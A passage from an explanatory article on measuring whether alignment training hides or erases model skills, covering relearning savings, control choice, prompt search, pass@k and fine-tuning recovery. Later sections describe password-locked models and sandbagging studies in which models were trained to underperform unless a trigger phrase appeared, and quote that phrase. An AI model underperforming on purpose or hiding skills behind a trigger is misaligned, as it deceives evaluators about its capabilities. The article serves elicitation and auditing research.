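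|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised network | 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.5% |
| Early pretraining checkpoint | 40,000 | 99.75% | 87.5% |
| Model trained on data without the skill | 10,000 | 99% | 50% |
| Control matched in everything but the skill | 6,000 | 98.3% | 16.7% |

X looks retained whichever control the tester picks. Y could look almost fully retained or mostly lost depending on the control, even though the aligned model is the same.

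#### A randomly initialised network

A network with random weights has to learn the language along with the skill. Compared with such a network, almost any pretrained model will seem to have retained the skill, including one that never had it.

Speech models indicate how large this effect can be. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognisers on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted from abroad. A model trained first on German reached 80% accuracy in French with 30% fewer updates than a model trained on French from the start. With a random network as the control, the savings formula therefore gives the German model savings of 30% on a language it had never been trained on. Models retrained on a first language they had learned and lost relearned it 14% faster than models with no experience of it. General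 experience with speech helped more in the first comparison than memory of a particular language did in the second.

Earlier learning can also slow later learning. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned its second task more slowly than its first, then learned tasks three to ten with increasing help from what it already knew. Using a random network as the baseline therefore usually overstates savings, but it can also understate them.

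#### An early pretraining checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the developer kept one from early in pretraining, before the skill appeared, it makes a convenient control because it already exists. It can already process language, so it is a fairer comparison than a random network. But it has seen less of everything, so it will learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the skill, which inflates savings.

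The comparison could also hide savings if the checkpoint already has part of the skill. Park and colleagues' image generators, for example, had part of the skill long before they could produce small blue circles on request. Such a checkpoint would score zero by default and then learn quickly, so the aligned model would seem to have kept little. Since a tester could raise or lower the savings figure by choosing a different checkpoint, it would be sensible to fix the choice before seeing any relearning results.

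#### A model trained on data without the skill

A developer could pretrain a second model as a control, on the same data with every example of the skill removed. The two models would have nearly the same general ability. But filtering is never that exact. Removing every passage that translates French would also remove much of the control's French vocabulary, so savings would include vocabulary as well as translation. If the filter misses some passages, the control learns a little of the skill and savings come out too low. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of pretraining. The developer would also have to pay for pretraining twice.

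The control needs the same alignment training as the model under test. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of having once had the skill with any effect alignment training has on learning in general.

Learning a related skill can leave some of the same traces as learning the lost one. Plantinga and colleagues compared a model that had started on German with their main comparison model, which had learned English before French. On a measure of how closely the early layers still resembled those of a German-only model, the German-first model scored 8.3% and the English-first model 6.3%, with widely overlapping margins of error. Most of the apparent trace of German could therefore have come from any Germanic language. The relearning advantage was more specific to German, since the German-first model had it even over models that had started on a related language.

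The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model never trained on the first language. These layers process raw sound, below the level of phonemes. So the models had kept some of their low-level processing of the language's sounds. Faster relearning of a complex skill therefore need not mean that the skill itself is intact in the weights.

#### A control matched in everything but the skill

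Ideally, the control would have had the same training as the aligned model, except for the training that taught the skill. Any difference in learning speed would then come from the skill. This is easy to arrange for an arbitrary association, such as pairing 17 with "doctor", but close to impossible for translation, because a model can't be taught everything else about French without also learning to translate it.

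Close matching also has a drawback, because the comparison leaves out whatever the control shares with the aligned model. If alignment training left a model's French vocabulary untouched and the control has that vocabulary too, the vocabulary adds nothing to savings, even though it may be most of what a developer would want the model to keep.

### The same behaviour with different weights

Lee and colleagues did train models on data without the skill, by keeping the models small. They were studying unlearning, training meant to remove a skill. They trained a reference model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" model of the same design on the English only. In a second version of the experiment, they trained the reference model on all four arithmetic operations and the oracle on addition and subtraction, with extra English text in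 place of multiplication and division.

They then trained the reference model to copy the oracle. For each token, the training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ p_oracle × log(p_oracle / p_copy)

The divergence is a sum over all possible next tokens and is zero when the models' predictions are identical. The copying covered both Korean and English text and continued until the divergence was close to zero. In any test on such text, the reference model's outputs now showed as little knowledge of Korean as those of a model never trained on the language.

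Finally, the researchers fine-tuned both models for 500 steps on the missing material, at several learning rates, and kept the best result at each number of steps. The former reference model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, and the same happened with multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialised network to copy the oracle in the same way, to check whether being trained as a copy makes any network learn quickly. It learned the missing material at about the oracle's pace. The two copies had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in learning speed must come from their starting weights. This is good evidence that a model can behave as though it never had a skill and still keep a large part of what it needs to learn it.

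In the language version, the oracle was trained on only half as many tokens as the reference model, which might have made it a slower learner in general. But the arithmetic oracle was trained for the full number of steps, and the result was the same. A more serious limit is that the copying targeted only outputs and stopped once they matched. Alignment training that lowers a translation score by accident has no such target, and this experiment doesn't show how much of the skill it would leave behind.

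### One fact with three histories

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, came much closer to a control matched in everything. This was possible because each "skill" was a single made-up fact, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. The 576 facts covered six relations, with eight possible answers per relation and 12 invented names per answer. Zhou excluded any candidate fact for which the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already ranked the intended answer first. Zhou used 384 of the facts to settle the procedure and the other 192 for the final test.

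Before any forgetting took place, each fact had one of three histories:

| History | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium, and Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha, and another entity, Dalooq, has the element zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium, and Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

In the Control history, the model saw the name and the answer as often as in the Learned history, but never together. The facts rotated through the histories across training runs, so no history had easier facts. A separate Fresh pool held 192 facts that the model first saw during relearning.

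Zhou then fine-tuned the model on a stream of about 3,000 other facts, without repeating the old ones, and the old facts faded. At step 100, where forgetting was deepest, Zhou took a copy of the model for every fact and trained it on two statements of that fact for up to 64 updates. The main measure was the log-odds of the right answer, where p is its probability among the eight possible answers:

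L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gain after u updates is L(u) − L(0), and Zhou averaged the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Savings here means the average gain in the Learned history minus the average gain in the Control history. It was 0.177 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), which multiplies the odds by about 1.19 and would raise a 50% chance to 54%. Across the three training runs, savings ranged from 0.160 to 0.209 nats.

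Practice at the question might explain this, since the Learned history, unlike Control, included being asked about Myrorak's element. The Wrong history gave the same practice with a different answer, and its average advantage over Control was −0.002 nats. This is evidence against the practice explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the competing answer could have interfered with relearning and cancelled any benefit from practice.

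#### The remaining gap

The model had not completely forgotten the Learned facts. Before relearning, they were still ahead of the Control facts by 0.38 to 0.43 nats, more than twice the savings. Subtracting L(0) removes this head start, but facts that start higher might also improve faster. Zhou estimated the savings without a head start in two ways, by regression and by comparing facts with similar starting levels, and the estimates were positive in every run. Both methods need enough Learned and Control facts with overlapping starting levels, so the results make it less likely that the head start explains the savings but don't rule it out.

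Zhou also looked for training that would close the gap. One recipe, which taught wrong answers at a high learning rate, reduced it to about 0.09 nats. By then the model's perplexity was about 1,900, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 1,900 equally likely tokens. Both histories scored the same because the model no longer worked, and Zhou excluded this result.

Savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250, while the gap in default performance shrank and then partly recovered. Over that range, how badly the model did on a fact did not reliably predict how much its earlier learning would help. At step 0, before any forgetting, measured savings were −4.89 nats because learned facts were already near the top of the scale and had little room to improve. The measure is therefore not meaningful for facts that the model still knows.

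#### What 18% means

Zhou also converted the result into updates. Fresh facts took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90%. Learned facts got there about 0.69 updates sooner than Control facts, which is about 18% of the median for Fresh facts. The fractions come from interpolating between the update counts that Zhou tested, the nearest of which are two updates apart.

Unlike the 0.177 nats, the 18% includes the Learned facts' head start as well as any faster learning, because a fact that starts closer to 90% needs fewer updates to get there. Including the head start is appropriate when measuring how much training it takes to restore a capability, since that measure should reflect everything the model still has.

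Savings of 18% mean that the model has to repeat roughly four fifths of the work, which doesn't necessarily mean that most of the fact is lost. The last part of a fact may take far more updates to learn than the first, so the share of updates saved can differ from the share of knowledge kept. The total is also so small that updates needed for any fact could greatly affect the result. If one update out of 3.8 went on getting used to the wording of the new statements, for example, subtracting it as Ebbinghaus subtracted his recitations would raise savings to about 25%. Because Control facts already had a familiar name and a familiar answer, the 18% covers only the link between them.

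Even so, "mostly lost" seems the better description for somebody calculating an alignment tax, because a developer who wanted the fact back would save less than a quarter of the updates. Somebody who had trained the model to forget a dangerous fact would care more that savings were above zero, because some trace of the fact remained. Ebbinghaus also emphasized what remained of his own lists when he wrote that a fifth of his original work had persisted after a month.

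The facts were invented, and a small model learned each one in only a few updates. Savings for a broad skill like translation, which a model learns over much of pretraining, could be very different.

### Runs that never reach the target

All these calculations assume that both models reach the target, but some runs are still below it when the budget runs out. Statisticians call such a run censored because the tester knows that it needs more than the budget to reach the target, but not how much more.

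Suppose five controls are trained on Y, with a limit of 20,000 examples each. Three reach the target, after 4,000, 8,000 and 10,000 examples, and the other two don't reach it within the limit. The aligned model needs 5,000.

| Treatment of the two unfinished runs | Control's cost | Savings for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out and take the mean | 7,333 | 32% |
| Count them as 20,000 and take the mean | 12,400 | 60% |
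| Rank them last and take the median | 10,000 | 50% |

Leaving out the control runs that don't finish is the worst choice, because it discards the controls that were slowest to learn the skill. Counting each of them as 20,000 still understates the mean amount of training needed. The median is unaffected as long as more than half of the runs finish, because it doesn't depend on how much longer the others would have taken.

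Zhou used the Kaplan–Meier method, which handles runs that stop at different points, for example because one crashed. It estimates the share of runs that have not yet reached the target by multiplying together, for every cost at which some run succeeded, the share of the remaining runs that did not:

share still below the target = Π (1 − successes / runs still going)

The median number of updates is the point where this share falls to one half. When every run has the same limit, such as the 64 updates allowed for each of Zhou's facts, the method gives essentially the ordinary median.

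If most runs end before reaching the target, a tester can report only a bound on savings. If no control has reached the target after 20,000 examples, savings for Y are at least 75%. If the aligned model still fails at 20,000 and the control succeeds at 10,000, savings are at most −100%. If neither model reaches the target, the experiment gives no savings figure.

A lower target leaves fewer runs unfinished, but it also changes what is measured. Zhou used the development facts to set the threshold at 90%, the highest value that at least 70% of them reached in both histories. Savings at a stricter target might be larger or smaller, because the hardest part of relearning comes after the count stops.

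### Variation between seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Training the same model twice with different seeds gives different weights, and sometimes quite different savings. When Zhou repeated the comparison with all three histories, Learned beat Control by 0.239, 0.189 and 0.081 nats. The average of 0.170 was close to the original 0.177, but the largest result was almost three times the smallest.

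Zhou calculated the margins of error by resampling the facts within each trained model, so they reflect how much the result depends on which facts were tested, but not how much it would vary between training runs. Treating the three seeds as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.25 nats for the original experiment and −0.03 to 0.37 nats for the repeat, though Zhou acknowledges that three seeds are too few for a reliable interval of this kind. On this calculation, the original result looks fairly solid, but the repeat could not have established the effect alone because its interval includes zero.

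The problem is worse when savings are expressed as a share of the training the control needed, because that amount also varies between seeds. In one of Zhou's original runs, savings were 21% of the training Fresh needed, with an interval from −3% to 44%. A developer who compares one aligned model with one control can't tell whether a figure like 18% reflects retention or luck. Training several large controls would take a lot of compute, but fine-tuning the same control several times with different seeds takes little and shows at least part of the variation.

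Variation between seeds also made Zhou's original plan unworkable. The plan was to measure savings only once the Learned and Control histories had become equivalent in behaviour. One requirement was a Jensen–Shannon distance of at most 0.03 between their answers, where zero means that two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance never fell below about 0.042 without badly damaging the model, and Zhou at first took this as a failure of the training. But two models with the same history and different seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average, so even they would not have counted as equivalent under the planned margin. Anyone who wants to match an aligned model to a control before comparing how fast they learn needs to measure the distance between seeds first and set the margin above it.

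## Restoring a skill with prompts and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning can teach a skill from scratch. A tester can avoid much of that risk by leaving the weights alone and changing only the prompt or the number of attempts. A skill then counts as suppressed if some prompt or number of attempts within the budget brings the aligned model up to the target.

A budget of this kind can limit four different things:

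| Unit | What it costs | When somebody pays |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | Writing and scoring candidates | Once, during the search |
| Prompt length | More text for the model to read | At every question |
| In-context examples | Solved examples, and more text to read | Once for the solutions, at every question for the text |
| Samples per question | More answers, and a way to choose among them | At every question |

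A limit on the number of prompts tried, the length of the final prompt, or the number of samples per question does little to limit the other two. Suppose a tester has to try 500 prompts to find one short sentence that restores the skill. Anyone who copies that sentence needs only one prompt, but a measure that counts only the bits in the final prompt gives the same result for both people. Extra samples need no search, but the user has to generate them again for every question.

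### Changing the task that the model infers

Conjugate prompting, a method introduced by Kotha and colleagues in 2024, is an early example of recovering a skill without changing the weights. They developed it on small transformers (the type of network used in large language models) that learned linear regression from prompts. Each prompt listed pairs of x and y, where y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus some noise, and ended with a new x whose y the model had to predict.

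In some prompts the regression weights came from a fixed set that recurred throughout training, so the best strategy was to work out which member of the set fitted the data. In others the weights were new each time, and the best strategy was ridge regression, a standard way of estimating weights from noisy data. A model that doesn't know which kind of prompt it has should mix the two answers:

prediction = q × fixed-set answer + (1 − q) × ridge answer

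Here q is the probability that the weights came from the fixed set. When Kotha and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on prompts with weights from the fixed set, it got worse at the other prompts. They hypothesized that fine-tuning had mainly raised q and that the model could still do ridge regression.

To test this, they multiplied every y in the prompt by a constant and divided the model's prediction by the same constant. Ridge regression gives the same final answer either way, because its predictions scale in proportion to y. But the rescaled data no longer fit the fixed set well, so q should fall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ridge answer is 3 and the fixed-set answer is 5. A fine-tuned model with q = 0.8 predicts 4.6. After doubling every y, the ridge answer is 6. If the fixed-set answer stays at 5 and q falls to 0.2, the model predicts 5.8, which halves to 2.9. That is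 much closer to 3 than 4.6 was, with no further training. In the real experiment, rescaling recovered some of the lost accuracy but not all of it.

For language models, Kotha and colleagues used translation in place of rescaling. Their prompts gave worked examples of one task, but the last line contained an instruction for another. Instruction-tuned models followed the examples less often than their base models did, and this drop was generally smaller when the prompt was in another language. The ability to learn from examples had therefore survived at least in part. But the drop also partly reflected a changed preference, and a user who writes an instruction may well want the model to follow it, so counting the whole drop as an alignment tax would treat an intended change as damage.

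### Searching for a prompt without fooling oneself

A tester without a specific idea, such as translation, can try many prompts and keep the best. This inflates the result if the same questions are used to choose the prompt and to score it.

Suppose the aligned model's true score on skill Y is 40% with every prompt, and a tester tries 16 prompts on 16 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 16), or about 12 points. The highest of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt will appear to score about 62%. Skill X really did score 62% with ten examples in the invented table. With 256 questions, the standard error is 3 points and the best prompt will appear to score about 45%.

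The inflation is usually smaller than this, because prompts tested on the same questions tend to score too high or too low together. Choosing the best prompt inflates the score only through the error specific to each prompt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes this shared error in its model and also measures the inflation directly. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, kept each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions, and then scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points too high when there were 16 of them, and 1 to 5 points too high when there were 256.

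The validation scores from GEPA, a widely used program for optimising prompts, also overstated the gains when Hu and Tang ran it with 16 validation questions. On TREC, a test of sorting questions into categories, the scores implied a gain of 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, a similar test using bank customers' queries, they implied a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. A tester who relied on these scores and required a 15-point gain to call a skill suppressed would have done so on both tests, and been wrong on Banking77.

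The remedy is to score the chosen prompt on a reasonably large set of held-out questions. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the bias on average but left single estimates off by about 6 points. They estimated that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim. Two of these prompts tied at 66.7% on 24 development questions but differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out ones.

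A held-out set corrects the reported score but doesn't help the tester find the right prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) examined two standard ways of choosing a prompt from a few examples and found about a 27% chance of choosing one that was about 13% less accurate than an average prompt. So with too few selection questions, the tester can also make the opposite error, discarding a prompt that would have restored the skill and declaring the skill lost.

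Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the prompt that happened to win one search from the whole procedure of searching with a given budget and using the prompt it finds. A held-out score can describe either. The procedure's value is the score it would get on new questions, averaged over reruns of the search. This average better predicts what another tester would get with the same budget. But to show that the skill is there at all, one prompt that works on held-out questions is enough, even if most searches would have missed it.

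### Recovering lost variety

Alignment training often makes a model's answers more alike. Ask an aligned model for a joke about coffee ten times, and it may tell nearly the same joke each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this partly to the people who rate answers, who tend to prefer familiar text even when the alternatives are equally good. If their ratings include a bonus of weight α for text that the base model finds likely, and the penalty on drift has strength β, then among equally good answers the ideal result of RLHF is:

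aligned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

With γ = 5, the probabilities of two jokes that the base model tells 60% and 40% of the time become 88% and 12%. The model can still tell the less likely joke, but a user will rarely see it.

"Verbalized Sampling" proposes a prompt that asks a model for five responses together with their probabilities. The paper tests it on poem continuation, using the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 base model and checkpoints from each stage of its post-training. It measures diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of responses. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With the new prompt, it stayed at around 30%.

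Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe this as keeping 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but the prompt recovered only roughly 19.5 of the 34.6 points lost in alignment training, or 56%. With this prompt, the skill still counts as lost if the target is the base model's own diversity, but it counts as suppressed if the target is 25%.

Much of the effect may come from asking for several answers at once, because the model can then avoid repeating jokes it has already written. When people rated the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts got 1.83, a plain request for a list got 2.93, and the version with probabilities got 3.01. The probabilities mattered more for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on simple questions with many correct answers, the version with probabilities did about as well as asking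 for all the answers, or slightly worse. Prompting also doesn't recover all the lost diversity, since in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), restoring some of the base model's layers increased diversity further even with the same prompt.

A model that writes a varied list on request may still be unable to vary its answers from one call to the next. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this by telling models to pick from a few options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the total variation distance between the stated probabilities and the frequencies in 200 answers, which is zero for a perfect match and one for no overlap. Base models were mediocre at this, and instruction tuning made them worse, raising the average distance from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and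 from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on GPT-4o. Eight asked for one answer per call, with variations such as worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a warning about the bias. All eight failed, with average distances from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two asked the model to describe the whole distribution in a single call, and the distance fell to 0.03. They conclude that the model has learned the distribution but can't answer according to it.

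The result is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks, because the instructions stated the distribution and the model had to do little more than repeat it. The survey experiment is a better test, since the model had to supply the distribution itself. For 100 questions from American opinion polls, GPT-4o's direct description of how people answered had a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated respondents. So a tester who tried only the simulated respondents would have underestimated what the model knew about public opinion. But describing a distribution is a different skill from sampling from it, and no prompt restored the sampling. GPT-4o's base model also isn't public, so this part of the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from alignment training.

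### Several attempts at each question

Repeated sampling keeps the same prompt and gives the model more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. The table compares a question with p = 0.4, a question with p = 0.01, and pure guessing on a test with 30 possible answers.

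| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| 3.3% (guessing) | 3.3% | 28.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% |

The model needs three attempts at the first question and 120 at the second to have at least a 70% chance of success. The skill is therefore much harder to restore on the second question, but at 256 attempts the two questions look almost the same. Random guessing also looks as good as the model with that many attempts, so a never-trained control would pass the test too.

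Guesses get credit because the checker, a program that compares each attempt with the correct answer, counts a question as solved if any attempt matches. Picking one attempt out of 256 can take up to 8 bits of information, while naming one of 30 possible answers takes fewer than 5, so the checker can supply more information than the answer contains. A user without a checker gets 256 answers and no way to tell which is right. Guessing is much less of a problem for computer code, since a random program almost never passes a good set of tests.

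Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Pass@k* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in a set of probability problems at least once in 8,192 attempts. The answers to these problems took only 30 different values. Instead of pass@k, they propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Averaged over five kinds of maths problem, this model got 14.9% of the problems right in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths.

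They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 256, half of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds. This can be useful. If alignment training has pushed a skill down to one success in 200, pass@256 would probably detect it, while Cover@τ with a threshold of 20% would miss it. The tester then has to show that those rare successes aren't guesses.

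### Base models with many attempts

Researchers have used pass@k mostly to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards correct answers to maths or coding problems. RLVR aims to improve a skill, but the same comparison between a base model and its trained version works for an alignment tax, where training makes a skill worse.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison across several model families. They sampled n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and estimated pass@k as

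1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in ten, for example, pass@5 is 50%. When k equals n, a single correct answer earns full credit.

Here are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out competition maths problems, at three points in training:

| Model | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
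|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of RLVR | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The equal-budget gap is the base model's score minus the trained model's score when both get the same budget. After 450 training steps, the gap is −18.1 points with one attempt, meaning training raised the score, and +5.2 points with 256 attempts, meaning training lowered it.

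Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions that the base model could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. But the trained model may still be able to solve the problems it missed, with a lower chance of success per attempt. If that chance falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%, and the model would need ten times as many attempts to reach 92% again.

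*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how this could happen. The usual algorithm samples a small group of answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. With groups of eight, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, a problem the model solves on 1% of attempts gives a group with no correct answer 92% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that problem, while training on other problems makes it increasingly likely to give the answers it already gives most often, so rare correct answers can disappear even though the algorithm never penalises them.

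The main dispute is about whether base models reach correct answers by guessing. Yue and colleagues read through the base model's reasoning on problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in a school maths benchmark, and for 5 of 6 in the harder competition. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that base models often reach the right answer through wrong or incomplete reasoning. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

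Guessing probably explains some of the base models' advantage in maths, but it can't easily explain all of it. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on coding problems, where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests. The pattern isn't universal, though. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning to write formal specifications of what programs should do had solved 96.3% of the problems after 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

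Factual recall is the clearest case of a misleading default score. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on factual questions. The trained models were well ahead with up to 64 attempts per question, but the gap narrowed as attempts approached 256. Many of the facts that training seemed to have added were already in the earlier model, at low probability.

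### What success and failure establish

When a prompt restores a skill on held-out questions, the weights must already have held whatever the prompt didn't supply. A one-line instruction supplies almost none of the skill. Ten worked examples can supply more, since a model can learn a simple rule from them on the spot, so a control model that was never trained on the skill should see the same examples. If the test allows repeated attempts, the control should get the same number of attempts and the same checker.

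Failure is easiest to interpret when the tester samples repeatedly. If a model fails a question 256 times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that its chance of success on each attempt is below about 1.2% for that prompt and those sampling settings. The chance could still be 1%, and another prompt might raise it to 40%.

There is no comparable bound for prompts, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the prompts that might work. A tester can at least check whether different prompts fail on the same questions. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the best prompt failed on 49 of the 120 held-out questions, and every other prompt failed on those 49 too. More prompts of the same kind would probably not have helped. A different kind might have, as when Jang and colleagues stopped asking GPT-4o to play survey respondents and instead asked it what the respondents had said.

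A tester who holds the weights can also try fine-tuning, which sometimes recovers skills that prompts can't reach.

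## Restoring a skill with a few training examples

For fine-tuning, a tester can count the restoration cost in distinct examples. This is a practical unit, because people often have to write, buy or check the examples, while a short training run is cheap. But the training software can show the model the same example many times, so the count doesn't fix the amount of training:

gradient steps = distinct examples × passes over them / batch size

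In the invented table, 100 examples restored skill X. With batches of ten, one pass over them takes ten gradient steps and 20 passes take 200. A tester who stopped after one pass might have found X still below the target and called it lost at 100 examples.

### Skills hidden behind a password

After an ordinary drop in score, nobody knows for certain whether the model still has the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training prompts that called for a weak answer contained some other irrelevant sentence, so that the models would learn to respond only to the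 password.

A locked model's score with the password shows how much of the skill it still has, so that score is a natural target for fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on good answers to prompts without the password. They tested the models on new problems, since a model can memorise the answers to problems it was trained on.

| Task | Locked model | Source of the good answers | Recovery |
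|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | Close to the target with a few examples |
| Competition maths | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4 | Close to the target with a few examples |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | Fast at first, but well short of the target |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | The answer key | Close to the target with a few hundred examples |

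On the three tasks that need a long answer, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. One example is unlikely to have taught a model to code. Pythia-1B, the weak model in the coding experiment, still coded badly after training on good answers to about 380 problems. But it is much smaller than the model being tested, so it is only a rough stand-in for a similar model that never learned to code.

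Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, got a similar result with larger models. They locked two copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One copy, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and the other, Oak, only on a set of hacking challenges. For each test, they took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a problem, trained the locked model on it for many passes, and kept the version of the model that scored best. Training on one transcript per test restored every hidden skill.

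Training on the example raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. The lock can't explain the other 22 points, so the example must have either brought out ability that the original model wasn't using or taught something new. Models with nothing hidden improved too, one by 10 points on hard science questions and another by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

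A gain of 10 points from one example is therefore weak evidence that alignment training suppressed the skill, unless the base model gains less from the same example.

### What must match before two counts are comparable

A single training example takes little effort to collect, but Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models on it hundreds of times. They tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes with one example, and four, eight and 16 passes with 64 examples. Either way, the model processed between 256 and 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats, so restoring a skill with one example took about as much training as restoring it with 64. The researchers also chose the number of passes by its test score, which slightly inflates the results.

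MMLU may have needed more examples partly because its learning rate was ten times lower than that of the other tasks. Another reason, Greenblatt and colleagues suggest, is that a full answer carries more information than a letter and is harder to memorise. One letter out of four supplies at most two bits, so 100 MMLU answers supply at most 200 bits, while a single computer program can supply more than that. Because examples differ in how much information they supply, a skill that needs 300 one-letter answers isn't necessarily more deeply hidden than one that needs three programs.

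Poor examples can prevent full recovery. The locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama-7B but below the target, however many answers were used. A tester with no better examples would therefore have counted the skill as lost. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model.

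Correct examples can also fail to fully restore a skill if the model can't imitate them well or if they are worse than what it could do before. This probably explains the incomplete recovery on code explanations. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to write better explanations than the reference ones that the researchers used to restore the skill. When they used answers from the strong model instead, recovery came very close to the target.

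When there are no good answers to learn from but a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, the locked model can write its own answers and train on the best of them. Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of this with 640 answers in each. The training recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and code explanation. It did worse in maths, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and so hardly ever produced a correct solution to learn from. The tester supplied no examples, so a count of supplied examples would be zero even though 32,000 answers had to be marked.

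The skill the examples come from also matters. In the 2024 experiments, 512 examples from one branch of maths restored the other branches about as well as a mixture did, even when each branch had its own password. Cedar behaved similarly, and an example of a science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. But for Oak, an example from a reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points and had no effect on its hacking score. Oak's lock covered only hacking, so there was little for other examples to unlock. A tester who suspects that alignment training has suppressed one narrow skill should use examples of that skill.

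To compare how many examples it takes to restore two skills, or the same skill in two models, a tester can keep the source of the examples, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes allowed, and the rules for choosing examples and for stopping the same. The tester can also search over these settings with equal effort in each case, which is often fairer because the best learning rate for one model or task may be bad for another.

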